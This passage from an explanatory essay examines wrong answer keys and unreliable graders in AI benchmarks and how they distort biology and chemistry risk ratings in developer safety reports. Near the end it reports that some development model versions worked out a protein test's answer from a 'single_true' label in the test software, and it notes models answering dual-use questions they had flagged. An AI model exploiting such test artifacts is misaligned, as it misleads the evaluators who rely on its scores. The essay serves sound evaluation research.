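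Liu and colleagues describe their filter, which required minimum scores for completeness and safety, only for the training data. If they didn't also apply it to the test procedures, QFANG was trained on cleaner procedures than the ones used as its answer keys. The filter also doesn't measure yield, so a complete and safe procedure can pass even if it yields very little product.

Most sources leave out failed attempts. Van Tilborg and colleagues note that published recipes for solid materials rarely include purity and almost never include failures. A benchmark that needs bad examples therefore has to invent them. The researchers mention a model that predicts with 98.6% accuracy whether a material can be made, but its 80,000 negative examples were structures selected by computer rather than failed syntheses. Few chemists would publish an aspirin preparation that failed at 27 °C, so a grader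 that searched the literature might find no record of Answer C's mistake.

### Mistakes by question writers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions on many academic subjects. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected questions that leading models had failed to answer. This filter favours questions with wrong keys as well as difficult ones. Suppose 5 of 100 draft questions have wrong keys and models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps 19 questions with correct keys and all 5 with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

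In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It found that about 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own check.

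Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who made the exam, replied with lower figures in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure is 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed.

The share of answers an audit flags depends heavily on how it combines reviewers' opinions. Suppose three reviewers check sound answers, and each independently objects to 8% of them. At least one reviewer will object to 22% of the answers, but two or more will object to only about 2%. FutureHouse also counted misleading answers, which a reviewer might accept as technically correct. The two audits' results, 29% and 18%, therefore conflict less than they appear to. If the dissenting experts are right, even the lower figure would limit a perfect model to a score of about 82% on these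 subjects.

A model grader won't correct these errors. Phan and colleagues instruct theirs not to argue for any answer other than the key, so when the key is wrong, it will mark a correct response wrong even if it could have detected the error.

A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in February. Outside experts checked each question, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. The project's own experts then made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 after two separate teams had proposed each correction, and could not settle the remaining 689.

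Many questions needed only a better worked solution or clearer notation, so it doesn't follow that nearly three-quarters of the keys were wrong. The reviewers judged the answers valid for 67.3% of the chemistry questions that failed the first check. One biochemistry question gave wrong molecular masses, so no combination of three proteins and three lipids could add up to the stated total. Adding the masses would have revealed the error, just as dividing mass by molar mass reveals a wrong amount in a procedure.

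The next table shows how the corrections changed four models' scores on the text-only questions.

| Model | Revised questions: before | Revised questions: after | Whole exam: before | Whole exam: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |

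On the revised questions, where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, and DeepSeek-V3.2 cut its gap to Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 points to less than 3. On the whole exam, the four models kept the same order, but their scores moved closer together.

Part of the increase may come from how the researchers found the errors. They used the models' attempts to identify suspicious questions, so they would tend to pick questions on which models had scored badly. Some of the corrections also came from models, although experts made the final choice. The increase was smaller in chemistry than in physics or biology.

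### Can agreement between models reveal a wrong key?

Checking every key by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers also use models to find the doubtful ones. Several strong models answer each question, and a program flags the questions where their answers match each other but not the key. An expert then reviews the flagged questions.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested the reliability of the answer key on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their results. Twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, answered every question. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same answer and it differed from the key.

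An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found 34 of these keys wrong. Yue and Vance judged another 29 wrong and could not resolve the remaining six. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the last two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third answer for the other.

A flag was therefore strong evidence of an error, but the method missed many errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this question set, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them, or 40%. If the method also catches 40% of previously unknown errors, the 63 confirmed errors imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number may be higher, because errors that are hard for models to detect are probably hard for human reviewers to detect too.

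A looser rule finds more errors but creates more work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. Manual review confirmed two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were difficult, or depended on an image or an earlier question.

**When the models share a mistake.** Let u be the chance that all the models unite against a wrong key, and v the chance that they unite against a correct one. When they do unite against a key, the probability that it is wrong is

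P(wrong key) = e × u ÷ (e × u + (1 − e) × v)

In the MMLU study, about 3% of the keys are wrong. About 40% of the wrongly keyed questions are flagged, compared with at most about 0.1% of the correctly keyed ones, so the probability that a flagged question has a wrong key is above 90%. If the models shared a misconception on 2% of the correctly keyed questions, that probability would fall to 38%, and most flags would be false alarms.

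Models often make the same mistakes in some subjects. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to questions about images. When two models were both marked wrong, they had chosen the same option in 64–74% of cases, compared with the 26–27% expected if their answers were unrelated. In some of those cases the models may have been right and the key wrong, so the 64–74% figure probably overstates how often models share a mistake.

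*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a smaller test on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both marked wrong on 12 questions and chose the same wrong option on six of them. About three matches would be expected by chance, but with so few questions the difference could be luck.

In one chemistry example from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed that an enthalpy change was 1,900 kJ/mol, but the key gave the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ/g. The models had followed the usual convention of reporting energy per mole. On another question, they all named the right product but omitted its three-dimensional arrangement, which the key required. In a titration problem, the models got both pH values right and failed only because they wrote them in a sentence instead of a list. A flag can therefore come from the models, the key or the comparison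 between them, and only a flag that comes from the key calls for a correction.

In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 questions that all twelve models in the study missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. This agreement is a good reason to check the keys, but no clinician did so, and the models may have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

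Agreement among models is harder to interpret for whole procedures. If all twelve models proposed sulfuric acid for the aspirin preparation, the phosphoric acid in the key could still be correct. The key might be too narrow, or sulfuric acid might just be more common in the models' training text. The method also misses errors that the key and the models share. If a model has learned a faulty procedure from the same patent used to write the key, its response matches and nobody checks it. Audits like this will therefore tend to find answers that were wrongly failed but miss those that were wrongly passed.

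### Testing judgement against 240 measured syntheses

Even a correct key records only what one chemist did. To find out whether a model can tell good recipes from bad ones, researchers need results from both. Van Tilborg and colleagues at the Paris company Altrove produced those results themselves.

The researchers chose eight oxides, which are compounds of oxygen with other elements, and tried to make each one with the same 30 firing profiles. The profiles varied in peak temperature, heating time, number of heating stages and atmosphere, while the precursors for each oxide stayed the same. Of the 240 attempts, 233 gave a measurable product, and the other seven samples melted onto their crucibles, evaporated or were lost.

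The researchers measured purity by X-ray diffraction. Each crystalline substance scatters X-rays in its own pattern, so they could estimate what percentage of a sample's weight was the intended oxide. A specialist checked every result. In one sample of a lithium-containing oxide, 91.4% was the intended material and the rest was two other compounds.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.6-Sol two recipes for the same oxide and asked it to choose the one that would give the purer product. In one pair, the first recipe called for eight hours at 1,100 °C in air and the second for four hours at 550 °C in a vacuum. The model compared each of 3,170 pairs twice, with the recipes in reverse order the second time. The researchers left out 375 pairs whose products were equally pure, since neither answer would have been right.

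GPT-5.6-Sol chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The test was repeated with parts of the recipes hidden to find out what information the model relied on.

| Hidden information | Accuracy: all eight oxides | Accuracy: four known oxides | Accuracy: three new oxides | Chose the hotter recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 72% |
| Oxide and precursors | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 88% |
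| Atmosphere | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 70% |
| Temperature | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 55% |
| All processing details | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 48% |

(The eighth oxide has one known and one unknown form that the measurements couldn't reliably separate, so it appears only in the total.)

Hiding the recipes' target oxide and its ingredients lowered accuracy by only four percentage points. Hiding the temperature lowered it by an average of about 14 points across the oxides. The model therefore relied mainly on a general rule that hotter firing works better, which was true of most of these oxides.

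One of the new oxides was an important exception to this average. Hotter firing tended to make the product less pure, and GPT-5.6-Sol was right on 62% of those pairs with full information but only 25% when the chemistry was hidden. Knowing the chemistry evidently kept the model from always choosing the hotter recipe.

The model was more accurate on known oxides than on new ones, as would be expected if it were recalling published recipes. With only seven oxides, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The known oxides also responded more consistently to heat, which would make them easier to rank even without recall.

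To test whether these judgements would save experiments, the researchers simulated a search in which a chemist runs the three most promising recipes in each round and records the results. Before any results were available, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the true order. A statistical model that learned only from the accumulating results did worse than random at first but caught up by the second round.

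A rule that ranked recipes by peak temperature, breaking ties by heating time, did about as well as GPT-5.6-Sol over the whole search. The rule scored 0.72 and the model 0.74, on a scale where 1 is the best possible order and 0.5 is an arbitrary one. But for the oxide that did better at lower temperatures, the rule scored 0.22 and the model 0.67.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol can make useful first guesses about firing conditions, but it doesn't show that the model can write a recipe, because both recipes in each pair were already complete. To write one, the model would also have to decide which precursors to use, how much of each, and how to prepare the powders. It would also have to pick a temperature from a continuous range, which is much harder than choosing 1,100 °C over 550 °C.

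The study also didn't score any responses against a published recipe, so it can't show how well key matching predicts purity. It does show the benefits of basing a key on results, since the correct answer in each pair comes from a measurement and failed recipes count as much as successful ones. Measurements also need checking. Van Tilborg and colleagues cite a re-examination of one automated laboratory's products, which found repeated problems in how the laboratory had identified them.

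### Running procedures on the bench

Researchers sometimes test models' suggestions in the laboratory. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) describes Chemma, a language model trained on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. On a standard set of patent reactions, its first suggestion for the starting materials matched the key 72.2% of the time. In a separate case study, chemists used Chemma to look for a ligand and solvent for a previously unreported Suzuki coupling. They found a suitable pair within 15 experiments and isolated the product in 67% yield.

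The laboratory result is stronger evidence of practical value than the benchmark score, because no published answer existed for the model to recall. But it is a single success, achieved using Chemma together with chemists and a separate method for choosing the next experiment. Kumar and colleagues warn against crediting a language model with what a whole system achieved. The two figures also come from different tasks, so they don't show whether models that match the key more often do better in the laboratory.

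To answer that question, researchers would have to score a set of model-written procedures against a key and then run the same procedures. They should choose some with high scores and some with low ones, and the chemists running them should not know which are which. The results would fall into four groups:

| | Procedure works | Procedure fails |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Correctly passed | Wrongly passed, like Answer C |
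| Low score | Wrongly failed, like Answer B | Correctly failed |

Running only the high-scoring procedures would show how many answers the grader wrongly passed, but not how many it wrongly failed. If the true success rates were 80% for high-scoring procedures and 60% for low-scoring ones, researchers would need to run about 80 from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for preparations as quick as aspirin, but it would take a long time for reactions that need a day of heating and another day of purification.

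They would also have to define success in advance, because a procedure can make the product but give only a 4% yield or leave it heavily contaminated. They should repeat any failed run, since the cause might be a wet flask or a spilled sample rather than the procedure. For reactions with a known yield, running the key's own procedure alongside would show whether the laboratory can reproduce the source's result.

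### Keys from protocols that someone got to work

A cheaper option is to use changes that scientists have already tried. The software company Benchling did this for biology with its benchmark BenchBench-Protocol. Its co-founder Ashu Singhal explains in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that scientists usually start from a published protocol and adjust it until it works in their own laboratory. For example, they may substitute a reagent they already have, or change a concentration or an incubation time. Benchling took these changes from thousands of real experiments and had several experts review them.

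Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, GPT-5.6 scored 47.1% and the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 45.7%. According to Singhal, the models often gave sensible-sounding advice that ignored how experiments behave. They accepted measurements without considering calibration, treated samples as pure despite visible signs of impurity, and overlooked small changes in technique that can ruin an experiment. The company that published this account offers to help others evaluate AI, so it has an interest in showing that such tests are needed.

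These keys are more closely linked to laboratory success than patents are, because someone made each change to get a protocol working. But a successful change may suit only one laboratory's instruments or supplies, and Singhal acknowledges that it takes care to separate such changes from those based on sound scientific reasoning.

The scores still measure agreement with what a scientist did, not what would happen if someone tried the model's suggestion. Suppose a published aspirin procedure used a 60 °C bath for 15 minutes and left some salicylic acid unreacted, and a chemist fixed this by raising the temperature to 80 °C. Heating at 60 °C for an hour might also have worked, but a model that suggested it would earn full credit only if the rubric allowed for a longer reaction time.

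## How are these scores used to judge whether a model is dangerous?

A model that can rescue a failed preparation is useful to a student, but it might also help someone with little training and bad intentions. AI developers and governments therefore use protocol questions to judge how much laboratory help a model could give, usually before its release. If the scores are high, the developer can add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a developer often can't undo the release of downloadable weights, so sound evidence is especially important before releasing them.

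OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, explains how the company uses these scores. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The company believes one of the novice's main obstacles is a lack of laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. Its evidence for the rating includes four sets of questions that test these skills.

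All four are about biology. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and uses the biology results to judge both. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for separating chemical from biological threats, although its author accepts that a pathogen can spread by itself while most chemicals can't. A biology score is also little evidence of whether a model, a key or a grader can handle solvents, equivalents and workups.

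### Two free-text tests and their thresholds

ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse. Each question describes a common published protocol with a serious error in it, reports the bad result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of these questions into short-answer ones. (ProtocolQA2, described earlier, is a later set.)

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote 52 biology protocols that they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused, and independent experts reviewed the results. None of the 156 questions is based on a procedure available online.

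OpenAI also gave ProtocolQA to 19 PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory experience, and TroubleshootingBench to 12 PhD experts. It uses the 80th percentile of each group's scores as a threshold, so about four in five experts scored no higher. Because the groups are so small, the threshold depends heavily on one or two people's scores. With 12 experts, it is close to the third-best score.

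Key matching gives no credit when a model refuses to answer a question, but a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and someone might find a way around the refusal. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts refusals as correct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out. The table applies all three methods to GPT-6 Astra. The figures that leave refusals out are calculated from the other two scores.

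| Test | Threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, free text | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench, free text | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting, choose all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether the model scores above the threshold depends on how refusals are graded. Counting them as correct gives an upper bound on the model's score, which is sensible for a safety test. Testing a version of the model trained not to refuse is more direct. OpenAI did this for its "Critical" rating, which concerns help for experts rather than novices.

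GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds when refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. The company doesn't require proof of danger for this rating. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that an earlier system received the same rating, and that the company switched on the safeguards, without definitive evidence. The two GPT-6.2 models released in November were also rated High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

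OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench because it may be approaching saturation, the point at which better models no longer score much higher. The model scored only 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals counted as right, and saturation at that level would be surprising if all the keys were sound and complete. Some of the remaining questions may have keys that even a good answer is unlikely to match. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, still includes sections on both free-text tests.

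### What changed when multiple choice became free text?

OpenAI says free text makes ProtocolQA harder and more realistic. Scores were lower on the free-text version. Human experts averaged 79% on the multiple-choice version, while the 80th percentile score on the free-text version was 54%. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 81% on multiple choice, while GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, scored 41.4% on free text.

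Guessing explains only part of the difference. If someone knows the answer to a share q of the questions and guesses the rest from k options, then

expected score = q + (1 − q) ÷ k

With four options per question, someone who knows 72% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 79% on average. The gap between 72% and 54% must have causes other than guessing. The two groups of experts were different, and OpenAI used only some of the questions. A person who can't think of a fix may also recognise it in a list or rule out the other options.

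The new format also changes how the key is used. In a multiple-choice test, the key only has to be better than the other options, and the question writer can leave out other fixes that work. In a free-text test, the grader has to compare the key with any fix that people or models can think of, including others that work.

Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the drop comes from harder questions and how much from wrongly failed answers. Experts could find out by judging a sample of the failed answers without the key.

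Small differences between models are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.1% on free-text ProtocolQA. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.8 percentage points lower a month later, a difference of three questions out of 108. Astra also refused more often on some of these tests, so its lower score is poor evidence that it knows less about protocols.

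### How grading errors change the rating

Let t be the share of a model's answers that would really work. Let f be the share of those good answers that the grader wrongly fails, and p the share of the bad ones that it wrongly passes. The model's score is then

score = t × (1 − f) + (1 − t) × p

Suppose 60% of a model's answers would work, while an expert at the 80th percentile gets 54% right, so the model is better than the expert. If the grader wrongly fails 20% of the model's good answers and wrongly passes 5% of its bad ones, the model scores only 50%. If careful human markers graded the experts without error, the threshold set by the expert's score stays at 54%, and the model appears to be below it.

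If the same grader marks the experts' answers with the same error rates, the threshold falls to 45.5% and the model is above it again. Grading errors can therefore leave the comparison intact, provided they affect people and models equally. An error that affects only one side changes the result as follows:

| Grading error | In the model's answers | In the experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly failed | Model looks less capable than it is | Threshold is too low, so the model looks more capable |
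| Wrongly passed | Model looks more capable than it is | Threshold is too high, so the model looks less capable |

A small number of grading errors can move a score across a threshold. On ProtocolQA, GPT-6 Astra failed about 59 questions, with refusals counted as right. If ten of the answers marked wrong would have worked, its score would have exceeded the 54% threshold. On TroubleshootingBench, it passed about 76 questions with no credit for refusals. If 19 of those passes were grading errors, its unadjusted score would have been at the threshold instead of well above it.

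Neither set of errors necessarily changes the final decision. A higher ProtocolQA score would only have put the model above all four thresholds instead of three. But a developer using only ProtocolQA would have reached the opposite conclusion from one using only TroubleshootingBench.

Overstating a model's ability can lead a developer to restrict it unnecessarily, inconveniencing students and researchers with ordinary questions, while understating it can lead to a release without the safeguards it needs. Counting refusals as correct protects against one source of understatement, but not against answers that a grader wrongly failed. To catch those, a cautious developer would have experts reread the failed answers, starting with the tests where the model scored just below the threshold.

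Graders may be particularly unreliable in this area. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks in 12 disciplines, argues that automated judges often lack specialist knowledge and rely on superficial features of the text instead. Such a judge could rate a fluent answer as dangerous even though it would fail in the laboratory, or rate a correct answer as harmless because its wording is unfamiliar.

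### What makes an expert baseline fair?

BioLP-bench is another biology test in which a model has to find a mistake in a protocol. The next table compares early results on BioLP-bench with those on the original, multiple-choice ProtocolQA.

| Who took the test | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 79% | 38% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 48% | 7.1% |

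A model that scored 38% would match the experts on BioLP-bench but be far behind them on ProtocolQA. A raw score is therefore of little use for judging danger unless people have taken the same test.

The experts and o1-preview both scored roughly half as much on BioLP-bench as on ProtocolQA, and o1-preview was close to the experts on both. BioLP-bench may simply be about twice as hard, but the weaker models fit this pattern less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 61% of the experts' score on ProtocolQA but only 19% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o reached 67% and 45%.

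Guessing could account for some of this, because it raises low scores most. If ProtocolQA had four options per question and everyone guessed when they didn't know, GPT-4o would have known about 37% of the answers and the experts 72%. Under those assumptions, correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4o's score from 67% to 52% of the experts' score, not far from its 45% on BioLP-bench. Claude's falls from 61% to 43%, which is still more than twice its share on BioLP-bench. The two tests probably also measure somewhat different skills.

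The experts also differed in experience, with PhD-level scientists for ProtocolQA and graduate students for BioLP-bench, which had a limited budget. If more experienced scientists had scored 50% on BioLP-bench, o1-preview's 36% would have looked much less impressive. The time each group had could also matter.

A fair comparison between people and models requires the same key and grader for both, but that may not be enough. If the grader rewards over-answering, a model that lists several causes has an advantage over an expert who names only one. The grader may also favour the most conventional fix and deny the point to an expert who suggests a different one that works in their own laboratory. Researchers can reduce these differences by asking everyone for one main cause, setting the same length limit and hiding from the grader who wrote each answer. They should also estimate f and p separately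 for people and models.

### A government-backed test in chemistry

The most relevant recent test for chemistry is DualChem, which Scale AI developed with input from CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on subjects including synthesis procedures, purification and molecular design. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the same request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm.

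Scale AI tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The company also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a model and about 48% with one.

This rise of 16 percentage points, called uplift, is more informative for a safety decision than the model's score alone because it measures how much better a person does with the model's help. In biology, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* found that novices with access to language models did better than novices with only the internet, and beat the expert baselines on three of four tests.

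But uplift depends on grading too. If the grader makes errors at the same rates for both groups, then

measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − f − p)

If f is 20% and p is 5%, a measured uplift of 16 points means a true uplift of about 21 points, so the error makes the model look less helpful than it is.

The opposite can happen if the grader treats the two groups differently. Suppose 30% of answers would work whether people wrote them alone or with a model, so the model gives no real help. The grader wrongly fails 10% of the good answers in both groups. It wrongly passes 5% of the bad answers people wrote alone, but 25% of the bad answers they wrote with the model, because these are more fluent and closer to the key's wording. People working alone then score 30.5%, and people using the model score 44.5%. This looks like a large uplift, though the model improved only the writing.

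Sehwag's announcement doesn't explain how Scale AI scored the answers or whether chemists checked the grades, so readers can't estimate either error from it. It reports that people with a model's help did about as well as the average model alone. If they mostly copied what the model wrote, the study partly measured the model a second time, along with any preference the grader has for the model's style.

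DualChem also found that models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway. Their judgements of a risk's severity agreed only weakly with the experts'. A benchmark score can't show this, because a correct answer earns the same credit with or without a warning.

### What should developers disclose?

Outsiders can judge these comparisons only if the developer describes them. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, includes a checklist for this purpose, written after consultation with 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could fully describe a bad grader and still comply.

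Under STREAM, a report should state the number and type of questions in each test, the scoring method, and how the developer wrote and checked the grading criteria. If people graded the answers, the report should describe who they were and how well they agreed. If a model graded them, the report should identify that model, describe any modifications to it, explain the grading process, and state whether anyone compared it with human graders or other model graders. For a human baseline, the report should explain who took part, how the developer recruited them and how their test differed from the model's.

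The table applies some of these questions to the two free-text entries in the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Question | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| How many questions? | 108 | 156 |
| Where do the questions come from? | An existing multiple-choice set | PhD scientists' own protocols, with expert review |
| Who or what graded the answers? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Did anyone check the grades? | Not stated | Not stated |
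| Who set the human baseline? | 19 PhD scientists | 12 PhD experts |
| How did OpenAI recruit them? | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI may have published some of this elsewhere, but a reader can't tell from these entries whether the same grader scored the experts and the model, and the comparison with the threshold depends on it. McCaslin and colleagues raised a related concern about OpenAI's earlier report on o3, which also used the free-text version of ProtocolQA. They accept that changing a test in this way can improve it, but say outsiders can't follow the change unless the developer documents it well.

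STREAM also asks developers to state what result would change their conclusion, and whether they decided this before testing. This prevents a developer from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the score. OpenAI gave a partial example in August, when it skipped one of three tests for the Critical rating. The model had already scored below the threshold on the other two, so under the company's majority rule the third couldn't change the outcome. A majority rule is easy to check, but it counts a badly graded test as much as a well-graded one.

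Another item on the checklist is how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one outside assessment. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model. That was enough time for SecureBio to report that one test version rarely refused certain requests and for OpenAI to change how that version handled them, but it would be very little time for experts to recheck hundreds of free-text grades.

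### Should the questions stay secret?

Evaluators have two good reasons to keep the questions and keys private. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a collection of expert answers could help someone cause harm. If the questions appear online, later models may also learn the answers in training and score higher without any gain in skill. OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench around unpublished protocols partly to prevent this.

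Keeping a test secret means fewer people can find its mistakes. Outsiders could audit Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions and answers, and they found many answers that experts disputed. A secret test may have just as many errors. The developer also has little reason to look for answers wrongly marked incorrect if a low score allows it to release a model with fewer restrictions.

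Some faults are visible only to someone with full access. In one protein-binding test, the model wasn't supposed to know that only one of the five candidates was correct. OpenAI examined the transcripts and found that some development versions had worked this out from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". OpenAI retired the test and published the reason, but no outsider could have discovered the fault from the scores.

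As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues propose letting developers leave sensitive details out of the public report if they give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. To check the grading, the third party needs the keys, the responses and the individual grades, as well as specialists who can judge whether an answer marked wrong would work. It wouldn't have to read everything. If it checked 60 randomly chosen keys and found no mistakes, it could be at least 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the keys were wrong.

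Much of the remaining information isn't dangerous. A developer could publish its general grading instructions, the name of the model grader and its rate of agreement with experts without revealing any questions. It could also run the same grader on harmless preparations such as aspirin, with errors planted in some of them, and publish every answer and grade. Outsiders could then see how the grader treats a different acid or a missing step, but not whether the secret keys contain mistakes.

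An answer key based on unpublished measurements can also be kept secret at first and checked later. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. For each experiment, the model estimates the probability that the result supports a hypothesis. The key comes from the experiment, so nobody has to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, and anyone can check the key once the academics publish their results. But 21 results are too few for a precise score. If a model predicted 70% of them correctly, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points. Bio-Probe also can't show whether a model could write or repair a procedure, because it tests only prediction.
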